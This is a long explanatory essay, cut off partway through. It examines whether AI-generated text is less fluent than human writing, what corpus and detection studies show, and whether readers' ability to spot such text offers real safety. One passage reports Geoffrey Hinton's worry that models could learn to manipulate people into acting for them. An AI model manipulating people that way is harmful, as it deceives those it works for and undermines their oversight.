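# Whether machine-generated text lacks human fluency, and whether that gap can be relied on for safety

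## The argument from weak fluency to safety

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. OpenAI's GPT series and its chatbot ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Some people expect fraudsters and propagandists to use these systems to produce lies in bulk. Some researchers fear that far more capable successors could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival, which the literature calls an existential risk.

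One reply to these worries is that machine text reads slightly wrong and lacks the ease of a person writing or talking. People therefore recognise it, and a machine that people recognise can't do them much harm. Everyday experience gives this argument some support, since most readers have met an email or an essay that sounded like a chatbot. But the argument combines several claims, and it depends on the word "fluency", which people use for at least two different things.

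### How models write and how to score a judge

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read language is. Fluidity is how smoothly it moves from sentence to sentence or from turn to turn, including timing and adjustment to the other speaker. If someone texts a friend that her dog Biscuit died last night, and four flawless paragraphs on coping with bereavement arrive one second later, every sentence is fluent but the exchange isn't fluid at all. A reply of "oh no. oh god, Biscuit??" is fluid but not fluent.

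Either kind of shortfall could reveal that a machine wrote a text, and so could other features, such as a pet phrase or an oddly tidy structure. From here on, "the gap" means any difference between machine and human text, in fluency or anything else, that a judge could use to tell them apart. The judge may be a reader, a conversation partner or a program. A program that labels texts as human-written or machine-written is a detector.

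Models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "Peanut butter and", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps one in two for "jelly" and one in 1,024 for "pineapples". The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it and runs the model again on the longer text. Language researchers writing in The Conversation in June 2022 traced this task back to the n-gram models of the 1950s, which counted how often phrases occurred. Modern models learn from much more text and can relate words that are far apart, but they still estimate which word comes next.

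The same probabilities give a measure of how unexpected a word is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

With the invented figures above, "jelly" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "pineapples" 10 bits. The average surprisal of a whole document indicates how predictable the writing is, so it is a natural way to look for text written by a machine that favours likely words.

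A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. If asked for the capital of Peru, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Chile, because quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training rewards preferred answers or successful task completion, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers "Lima". Base models and assistants can write quite differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

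The obvious way to score a judge is to compare their accuracy with chance level, the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 50% when half the texts are machine-written. Accuracy alone can mislead. If a tenth of the texts are machine-written, a judge who calls every text human-written scores 90%. Two other measures help identify such a judge. Recall is the share of machine-written texts that a judge correctly flags, which is zero in this case. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a judge wrongly flags as machine-written. If a teacher reads 100 machine-written and 100 human-written essays, and flags 60 of the machine-written ones and 5 of the human-written ones, the teacher has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

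### The four claims

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machine text is less fluent and less fluid than human text.
2. People can therefore tell it apart.
3. Once people know that a machine is writing, it can do them much less harm.
4. The gap will last as models improve.

In its strongest form, the argument requires only one reader to spot a fake post. A propagandist who wants to change public opinion has to publish many posts, which many people will read. Suppose that each reader has only a 5% chance of spotting a given fake post, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 readers spots it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. That reader can warn the others, and a campaign exposed on its first day has mostly failed.

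This is a decent argument, but it ignores false positives. If the same readers also have a false-positive rate of 5%, there is likewise a 99.4% chance that at least one in a group of a hundred will mistake a real person's post for a bot's. A single accusation is then no evidence that a bot wrote the post. The argument works only if recall is well above the false-positive rate, or if the accuser has some way to prove the point to everybody else.

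The claims can also fail independently. Machine text could have slightly lower average surprisal across ten thousand documents while each document looks ordinary on its own. The measured gap would then be real, but it wouldn't protect readers because they wouldn't notice it. Conversely, machine prose could be flawlessly fluent and people might still recognise it, for example because every answer ends with the same offer of further help. The claim about fluency would then be false, but the safety argument could still hold because it needs only some recognisable difference from human text. Showing that machine text is grammatical is therefore not enough to refute the safety argument.

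Recognising machine-generated text may also fail to protect people. Malicious code runs whether or not the victim can tell who wrote it, and someone may take bad advice from a chatbot while knowing that it is a chatbot. Finally, even if the argument holds today, it might fail with the next model. Developers sell these systems partly as writing tools, so they have a commercial reason to remove whatever readers find clumsy. An institution whose defences depended on clumsy prose would then have to notice the change in time, and it would be relying on the same readers the new model fools.

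### Where the reasoning comes from

Much of the argument from weak fluency to safety looks like the reverse of one OpenAI made. In February 2019, the company announced GPT-2, a model whose text struck many people as astonishingly humanlike, but released only a smaller version because it worried that others would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Critics accused OpenAI of feeding hype and of withholding a model that other researchers needed to study. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November.

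Although the dispute was heated, both sides linked a model's danger to the quality of its text. OpenAI based its case for caution on that quality. In their 2020 paper on GPT-3, the next model in the series, its researchers made the general claim that the potential for misuse rises as the quality of generated text improves. The same premise also gives a reason for calm, because if good text is what makes a model dangerous, a model that writes badly is fairly safe.

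The reversal works only for harms that depend on convincing text. Even for those harms, it only ranks models against one another. It doesn't establish how good text has to be to deceive a hurried reader, which anyone relying on bad prose for safety would need to know.

The claim that people can recognise machine-generated text was circulating a few years later. A blog post from March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, described how Gary Smith had tested sentences on GPT-3 for a sceptical article. The blogger quoted Wikipedia's remark that GPT-3's text can be hard to distinguish from a person's, but observed that nobody would have had difficulty with Smith's examples. One of Smith's questions was about the safety of walking downstairs, which tests whether an answer makes sense at least as much as whether it reads well. So even this very favourable example is weak evidence that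 people recognised the text by its poor fluency.

In the same weeks, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, was asking AI researchers about the case for worrying about advanced AI. Gates conducted 97 interviews in February and March 2022, mostly with people randomly selected from those with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) made an early batch of 11 interviews public that May. This batch had a different mix, with six conference authors and five people Gates had picked as particularly useful to talk to about safety.

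A later analysis of the interviews gives the common reasons for rejecting the alignment problem, the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Some researchers expected the ordinary course of AI development to solve it. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, or held that perfect alignment isn't necessary. Still others expected people to find and fix faults by testing systems before release. None of these reasons concerns how machines write, although a list of common reasons would leave out a rare one. The argument from testing is the most similar to the fluency argument, since both depend on people noticing trouble early. But testers look for bad behaviour, which can occur even when a system writes well.

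The sceptical computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) was calm about AI because of long timelines, not because machine-generated text was clumsy. The interviewee put general AI more than 50 years away and doubted that current methods would get there, because nobody understood what the algorithms were doing and because they broke down outside the narrow settings they were used in. When Gates remarked that scaled-up models now generated text that "kind of passes the Turing Test in some ways", the interviewee didn't contest it, and granted that the leading laboratories had produced extremely impressive results. (The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a judge in conversation can tell a machine from a person.) The interviewee also completely agreed that a highly intelligent system would fail to optimise exactly what its designers intended.

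People make the fluency argument informally, more as a reaction to awkward output than as a thesis with a named author. That may be why they seldom separate its parts.

### The opposite worry

Other people worried that the same models' text was too good. After a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, had a sense of self, citing its eloquence about its supposed feelings, the researchers in The Conversation argued that people habitually infer a mind behind fluent words. This habit saves effort in everyday conversation because listeners can infer a speaker's beliefs and goals from very little, but it also leads people to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model that has none.

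They asked GPT-3 to continue a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples, and it produced a short, sensible recommendation of the combination. They then gave it the start of a sentence claiming that peanut butter and feathers taste great together. GPT-3 generated an explanation that both have a nutty flavour and that the smoothness of the peanut butter offsets the texture of the feather. The second answer is as grammatical as the first, so a reader could recognise it as machine-generated from its content, but not by skimming for awkward phrasing.

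The same article points out that listeners often wrongly judge speakers with a foreign accent to be less intelligent. In one version of the fluency argument, people make the same mistake about machines. They conclude that a system that writes badly can't think, and therefore can't be dangerous. This argument is different from the one that relies on recognizing machine-generated text, and it is weaker. A system could write stilted English and still be very good at finding security holes in a bank's software.

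By 2023 some of the field's most senior figures were saying that the gap had closed, at least for a casual judge. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the top prize in computer science for work on neural networks. He told the Associated Press that people can talk to these systems and believe they are dealing with a human, and that "They're difficult to spot." Bengio thought that the latest models already passed the Turing test, at least on the surface, and his main fear was that people would exploit them for disinformation, cyberattacks and the destabilising of democracies. This was an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but experiments in which most readers do little better than guess support it more than they support the blogger's confidence about GPT-3.

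Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that prize, had a different concern. He said that models will have learned how to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli, and that a system that can't pull levers itself could still get people to pull them. This wouldn't require people to mistake the machine for a human, so recognizing its text as machine-generated might not protect them.

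### Scepticism without the fluency claim

Many informed people still doubt that language models are an existential danger, but they mostly either don't discuss fluency or accept that the models have it. In a conversation about GPT-3 that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed that the model generates fluent text but denied that this was genuine intelligence. He wouldn't want anyone to rely on it for foreign policy. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of most current language models, told the Associated Press in 2023 that talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons was unproductive and harmful to practical policy. He offered no opinion on whether people can recognise machine-generated text.

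An essay in Communications of the ACM attempts something closer to a proof. It argues that to be dangerous, as opposed to merely able to cause damage, an entity must pursue a goal. It therefore needs a plan made of sub-goals, and must know that it has achieved one before moving to the next. That requires an ability to decide what is true, which the essayist says language models lack. The argument would apply equally to a model with perfect prose. Its weakness is the opening distinction, which excludes the cases that worried OpenAI in 2019, where a person supplies the goal and checks the progress while the model does the writing.

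The clearest example is *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a February 2025 post by Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath. He accepts that models are fluent and regards this as the immediate problem. Bad actors can now produce fake news "in perfect English" at almost no cost, and he thinks the threat to democracies is hard to overstate. His advice is nearly the opposite of the fluency argument. He says people should stop treating polished language as a sign of authority, because scam emails and student essays will both become more polished.

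Tayyar Madabushi bases his denial of an existential threat on a theory of how models work. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that appear in larger models without explicit training, and some feared that autonomous planning might appear the same way. He attributes these abilities to in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following examples in its prompt, combined with memory and linguistic proficiency. In his view, such a system needs explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, so it lacks the independent reasoning it would need to threaten anyone. It is open to dispute whether the theory holds for systems that developers train specifically for multi-step reasoning. But because the theory assumes that models use language well, evidence that machine prose was clumsy would slightly weaken the theory and would not support his conclusion.

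The wider profession seems to divide along similar lines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two groups disagree about control, and a member of either could think that machines write well or badly.

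## How machine text differs from human text when measured

In 2019, machine text was obviously less fluent than human text, even without measurement. Models writing more than a paragraph or so often got stuck repeating a phrase or produced nonsense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced both faults to the rule the software used to pick words from the model's predictions. These faults were among the easiest to fix because developers could change that rule without changing the model.

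### Repetition and drift in early models

A decoding method is a rule for picking words, and the obvious one aims for the most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Beam search tracks several candidate continuations at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the output attributed the study to the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the university's name over and over.

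A feedback loop causes the repetition. Each time a phrase occurs, the model gives it a higher probability of occurring again. After a few repeats, the most likely continuation is another repeat, so a rule that always favours the most likely continuation keeps repeating the phrase. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones.

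Pure sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. This avoids the loops, but it produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros" from the same unicorn story. The problem comes from the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely and whose probabilities the model estimates badly. If these tokens together held 1% of the probability at every step (an invented figure), the chance of drawing at least one token from the tail in a 200-token passage would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That token then becomes part of the context for everything after it, so the text drifts.

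Holtzman and colleagues' remedy, nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail. At each step the software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold p, such as 0.95. It discards the rest and samples from the set with rescaled probabilities:

P′(x) = P(x) / p′ if x is in the set, and 0 otherwise

where p′ is the set's total probability. The size of the set changes with the context. A few tokens may be enough after "Peanut butter and", while "My favourite animal is the" may need hundreds. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps the same number of tokens every time, which can be too many in the first case and too few in the second.

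Holtzman and colleagues tested the methods by having GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so their results convert easily into surprisal.

| Source of text | Average surprisal per token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 3.6 bits | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.6 bits | 73.66% |
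| Beam search (16 candidates) | 0.6 bits | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling (40 tokens) | 2.8 bits | 0.78% |
| Pure sampling | 4.5 bits | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 3.7 bits | 0.36% |

Human text is much less predictable than the text a model rates most probable. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious. Nucleus sampling came close to the human figures in both columns, but in one sample it confused stranded whales with birds, an error of content rather than phrasing. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability, meaning it could really occur at that point. This gives a theoretical reason why cut-offs like the one in nucleus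 sampling work.

### How flawless text can still be unusual

The table also shows that text can be unusual without containing mistakes. Suppose two writers finish the sentence "Grandma opened the oven and", and a model assigns the following made-up probabilities to their words.

| Writer A | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Writer B | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 | the | 1/2 | 1 |
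| smell | 1/4 | 2 | smell | 1/4 | 2 |
| of | 1/2 | 1 | of | 1/2 | 1 |
| fresh | 1/4 | 2 | burnt | 1/32 | 5 |
| bread | 1/2 | 1 | hair | 1/16 | 4 |
| filled | 1/2 | 1 | reached | 1/64 | 6 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | the | 1/2 | 1 |
| kitchen | 1/2 | 1 | dog | 1/256 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **10** | | | **28** |

Writer A's sentence averages 1.25 bits per word and writer B's averages 3.5. Both are grammatical and unobjectionable. A single sentence like A's isn't evidence that a machine wrote it, because people often write such sentences, but a ten-page story that never rose above 1.25 bits per word would be very unusual.

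A's sentence is also easier to read. People process predictable words with less effort, an established result that *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) uses as the basis for part of its study. So if machine text differed from human text only by being too predictable, it would be more fluent than human text, the opposite of the first claim in the safety argument. The two would still differ in regularity.

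### Grammatical habits

Besides being predictable, text can be regular in relying heavily on certain constructions. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured this for six models from 2024. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six genres, including academic articles, news, fiction and transcribed speech. They gave each model the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had output from all six models. To compare this output with the second chunk, which the human author had written, they counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

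OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and joined phrases with words like "and" 1.9 times as often. It used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often.

Reinhart and colleagues also reported effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is usually defined for paired texts as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The value was 1.38 for participial clauses, 1.23 for nominalisations and 0.81 for joined phrases. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 1.38 would mean that GPT-4o used more participial clauses than the human author in about 92% of the pairs.

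None of these constructions is an error, and they do not seem to reflect an inability to write otherwise. Reinhart and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 both as a base model and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions wrote in much the same noun-heavy style as GPT-4o. The version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was no closer to human style than the one with 8 billion. The base models instead had the older problem of repetition, and the smaller one repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

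Vocabulary provides the strongest support for the fluency claim in this study. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. These words are unremarkable in a novel but sound overwritten in a news report or a television script. Since fluency includes sounding natural, this counts as a small failure of fluency, though the words may simply be wrong for the genre in sentences that are otherwise good English.

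*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found similar differences in essays. Essays that people wrote with a model contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays they wrote by themselves. They were also less personal, with fewer arguments from the writer's own experience. Even when models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they raised the use of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. People revising essays typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

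The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a statistical model that used linguistic features to distinguish original scientific writing from versions an LLM had modified. Given one text of each kind, it would correctly identify the LLM version about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The LLM versions had more complex syntax and a higher proportion of content words, but the features explained only a modest part of the variation. The gap may be smaller in scientific writing because scientists already use a formal style full of nouns.

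### Excess vocabulary

All of these comparisons use texts that researchers generated for the purpose. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, instead looked for traces of language models in more than 15 million published biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted a method used to estimate excess deaths during the Covid pandemic.

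An earlier draft, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), sets out the calculation. For each word, the researchers extended its trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it. They then compared the actual share, p, with the predicted share, q, using both the ratio p/q and the difference p − q. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. "Potential" is a much more frequent word, so its ratio was unremarkable, but the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted. If language models caused that excess, at least 4.5% of abstracts were written or edited with one.

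Combining many such words gives a higher minimum. The published estimate is that models processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and 40% in some groups of papers. The excess words during the pandemic were nearly all about content, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In the draft's count for 2024, they were almost all style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

This is very strong evidence of a gap, but the gap has almost nothing to do with fluency. "Potential" and "crucial" are ordinary words, and an abstract that contains them reads perfectly well. Most of the evidence also appears only across large numbers of abstracts. "Potential" is so common that finding it in a single abstract is almost no evidence that a machine helped write it. "Delves" is an exception, since the ratio implies that about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing it wouldn't have done so on the old trend, but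 most abstracts don't contain it.

A year later the traces were far more common. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied a related method to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and found excess vocabulary in 89% of them by the end of 2025. The difference between 13.5% and 89% overstates the increase, because a full paper offers many more places to find a sign than an abstract does. But recent papers under human names no longer provide a clean sample of human prose, so researchers who need one to measure the gap have to use papers from before ChatGPT.

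### Sameness within and between models

A favourite word is a sign of machine authorship only because the model keeps repeating it, and several studies measure this repetition across texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. In its larger collections, the phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* reports that sentence length also varied less in news written by six models than in news written by journalists. More of the models' sentences fell between 10 and 30 tokens, while journalists wrote long sentences more often.

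A model can avoid repeating words within each story and still use the same words in every story. In the largest group of creative texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, a measure of lexical diversity averaged 191 for the models and 97 for people. The measure tracks how quickly a writer starts to reuse words within a single text, so it doesn't detect words that recur across stories. A reader would find the vocabulary of one story rich and notice the sameness only after reading many.

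Different language models also write alike. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found the models' writing highly homogeneous, including *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues). It also cites *StoryScope* (Russell and colleagues) for the finding that stories from different models converge on a shared range of narrative choices. These stories often state the theme or moral outright.

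Narrative choices are a different kind of evidence from word counts because they reflect what the author decided to say rather than how they worded it. If a story ends by stating its moral, someone could reword every sentence as fluently as they liked and the moral would still be in the last paragraph.

However, the resemblance is far from complete. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 laboratories, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to name the laboratory behind each text. It was right 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 20% of the time for the other eight laboratories. In its explanations, it associated GPT models with aphorisms, Claude with quiet endings that return to the opening of the story, and Google's Gemini with common default names for the invented people in its news articles. These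 explanations are a model's own account of its reasons, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reached a similar result by mapping the style of reviews from six models, which fell into distinct clusters. Models can be alike when compared with people and still differ from one another.

The sameness seems to be spreading to text that people publish, too. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the variance of linguistic complexity across online platforms dropped sharply when ChatGPT launched, and that more use of language models predicted lower variance afterwards. That evidence is observational, but the paper also reports experiments in which models polished or rephrased human writing, making it less varied while mostly preserving its meaning.

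### Dense prose in recent models

So far the measurements give the fluency claim little to work with. The study by Clark and colleagues is more promising because it measures features that psychologists have linked to difficulty in reading. It covers 14 models, nine of which were at or near the frontier of capability in September 2026: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, and counted several constructions that pack a lot into few words:

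- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator";
- relative clauses that omit "that", as in "the book the professor wrote";
- nouns turned into verbs, such as "calendar it";
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as when a conversation is "eating its own tail";
- long distances between words that depend on each other, such as a verb and its subject;
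- pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection.

All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than human writers did. In conversation, most of them also stacked more nouns, put grammatically linked words further apart and used more relative clauses without "that". The smaller Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were closest to the human essays in their word sequences and verbs. Within the Olmo family, rare word pairs were more common in the assistant than in the base model, and most common in the version trained to reason step by step. This fits Reinhart and colleagues' finding that the unusual style comes from post-training rather than the original training text. Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers in few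 words.

The human texts used for comparison have some weaknesses. The human figures for inanimate subjects and rare word pairs come only from higher-scoring essays by American school students. A professional columnist might well use more unusual word pairs than a good fifteen-year-old, and that wouldn't make the columnist's writing less human. For chat, the human text was film and television subtitles, which aren't much like a conversation about whether to rent or buy a home.

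Clark and colleagues' second comparison avoids this problem. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning roughly constant but replaces the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, a plainer wording must have been available. The leading models' text generally lost rare word pairs, odd verbs and clauses without "that". Text from the Llama models hardly changed on the word-pair measures, which suggests that the leading models' text was denser to begin with, and that the losses weren't only due to translation software favouring common wordings. The changes were also smaller in essays than in chat and coding, so the style may develop over long exchanges.

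The study did not time people reading the models' text or test what they understood. The link between these constructions and difficulty comes from earlier experiments on other sentences. Desai and colleagues describe the result as a dense style that is harder for people to read, which is a reasonable inference but goes beyond what they measured. Other measures of difficulty give conflicting results. In the group of creative texts where the models had the richer vocabulary, their writing also scored about twice as high as people's on text difficulty. Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* (2025) reported a shift towards grandiose words in more than 820,000 preprint abstracts.

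But in the English texts of *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), which express particular emotions, the human writing averaged 8.5 on the Dale–Chall scale, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral models scored 1.0 or less. The score rises with sentence length and with the share of words outside a list of familiar ones, so the models were using very simple words. Those are older models on a different task, and a model could write simple prose about joy but impenetrable notes on a software bug.

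The rare word pairs are also evidence against the popular idea that machine text is always too predictable. They are compatible with findings of low surprisal because surprisal depends on who or what is predicting. A phrase such as "reader-patience budget" could be likely for the model that produced it and still surprise a person or a simple program trained on Wikipedia. Low surprisal was a good description of text from GPT-2 with beam search, but it doesn't describe the leading models of 2026 in general.

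The difference in density may not last either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the uncertainty ranges didn't overlap in eight of them.

### Languages other than English

Nearly all of this evidence is about English, which is probably the language models write best. Corpus studies of other languages mostly look for the same things as the English ones. For example, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies the excess-vocabulary approach to Korean abstracts from 2018 to 2026. A shift in favourite words is evidence that Korean researchers use models, but not that the resulting Korean is bad.

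*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering nine languages with 16 sets of texts. It used human annotators rather than automatic counts, and found the main differences in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. Such differences can appear even in grammatical text. For example, a model can describe a wedding in faultless Arabic but leave out the details a local would mention. Explaining the differences in the prompt partly closed the gap in over half of the cases, so at least some of the gap came from the models' defaults rather than an inability to do better.

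Models may still produce clumsy phrasing in languages with little training text, and they probably write Wolof less smoothly than English. A direct test would compare how often native speakers and models produce unidiomatic phrases in each language. Without such a test, the claim that machine text lacks human fluency is a guess for these languages, though a more plausible one than for English.

### How much of the gap is weak fluency

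The studies share no common scale, so they can't be combined to calculate how much of the gap comes from weak fluency, but they do allow a rough ranking. Ungrammatical English accounts for almost none of the gap. Clark and colleagues say that even the constructions they call difficult are technically allowed by English grammar. The largest and best-documented differences are in regularity and sameness. Machine text uses participial clauses at five times the human rate and some words at more than a hundred times, and the same few style words are spreading through millions of abstracts. These differences make prose unnatural when a word appears in the wrong genre, but otherwise they leave fluency intact.

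Density is the part of the gap best described as weak fluency. It appears in the leading models' chat and coding work, so the claim that machine text lacks human fluency isn't simply false. On present evidence the effect is modest and varies between models, and its harm to readers is inferred from other experiments. The question of fluidity is still open, because these studies analyse wording, and even the chats in Clark and colleagues' collection were with a simulated user.

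Density is also a poor sign that a machine wrote a text, because people write dense prose too. Legal documents are a well-studied example, and they are hard to follow because of long-distance dependencies and similar constructions. A reader who has to reread a sentence can tell that it is badly written but needs other evidence to determine whether a person or a model wrote it.

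## Whether readers can tell the two apart

A difference found across thousands of texts protects readers only if they notice it in the text they are reading. Researchers test this by showing people finished texts and asking whether a person or a machine wrote each one. In most of these experiments, people are right 50% to 60% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. In a few, they are right about 90% of the time or more. The high scores mostly come from people who have learned what machine text looks like, often by editing it. Many other readers have mistaken beliefs about machine text, including that it reads worse than human text.

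### Early experiments and misleading cues

Readers could still tell GPT-2's text from human writing fairly well. In an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues (2020), which Wang and colleagues list alongside their own, people judged web text from that model correctly 71.4% of the time. Elizabeth Clark, Tal August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, then tested 780 online workers on stories, news articles and recipes. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 58%, and was lower for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper also reported that readers did worse on text from larger models.

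Elizabeth Clark's team also tried to teach people to tell the two apart, as Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) report in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. One group got written advice on which cues help and which mislead, another got examples with explanations, and a third compared a labelled pair of texts. Scores rose in all three groups, but the increase was statistically significant only in the group given examples.

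*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) examined the cues readers use to judge whether a person or a model wrote a job application, dating profile or Airbnb host profile. Readers were right 50–52% of the time, but they weren't answering at random. They tended to believe that a person had written any text that used first-person pronouns or contractions, or that mentioned family. These cues didn't separate the two, because a model that has learned from human profiles can write "I've loved hosting since my kids moved out" as easily as a person can.

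A reader who scores 50% at telling human from machine text may see no difference and guess, or may apply a definite rule that has nothing to do with who wrote the text. A reader with such a rule is easier to help, because the rule can change, but also easier to deceive. If the reader takes contractions and mentions of a daughter as signs of a human writer, anyone who knows this can ask a model to include them.

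### Recent results near chance

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to judge whether texts were written by a human or a machine. They drew on 500 texts in 10 genres, half of them machine-written, and kept 7,943 judgments after removing poor-quality ones. People were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". With so many judgments, the nine points above guessing are unlikely to be luck, but readers at this level still get about two texts in five wrong. Readers who explained their answers tended to associate monotony and incoherence with machines, but giving such reasons made very little difference to accuracy.

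*Bot or not*, a 2026 paper in Judgment and Decision Making by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested readers on fiction. In two experiments, 905 adults read one story by a person and one by ChatGPT and guessed the origin of each, but did no better than chance. According to Digital Trends, the two stories shared a theme, so readers could not use the subject as a clue.

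Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *Can Humans Tell?*, but their evidence is weak. They had 1,054 people rate pieces of news on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average rating for each of six models was close to the middle, and ratings of human-written pieces didn't differ significantly. However, about 98% of the pieces were machine-written, so if the 2,318 judgments were divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing. An average near the middle also doesn't mean that readers were unsure, since half could have been certain that a piece was machine-written and half certain that it was human-written. Finally, the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper states that each participant judged at least five pieces, which would give at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

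Some readers do better on other material. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a human or a machine had written justifications for moral and non-moral choices, with accuracy consistently above chance but below 75%.

### Readers who are usually right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got very different results. They hired nine native English speakers through a freelancing website. They used 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as National Geographic and the Wall Street Journal, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles one by one, explained each decision in a paragraph, and never learned which ones they had got wrong.

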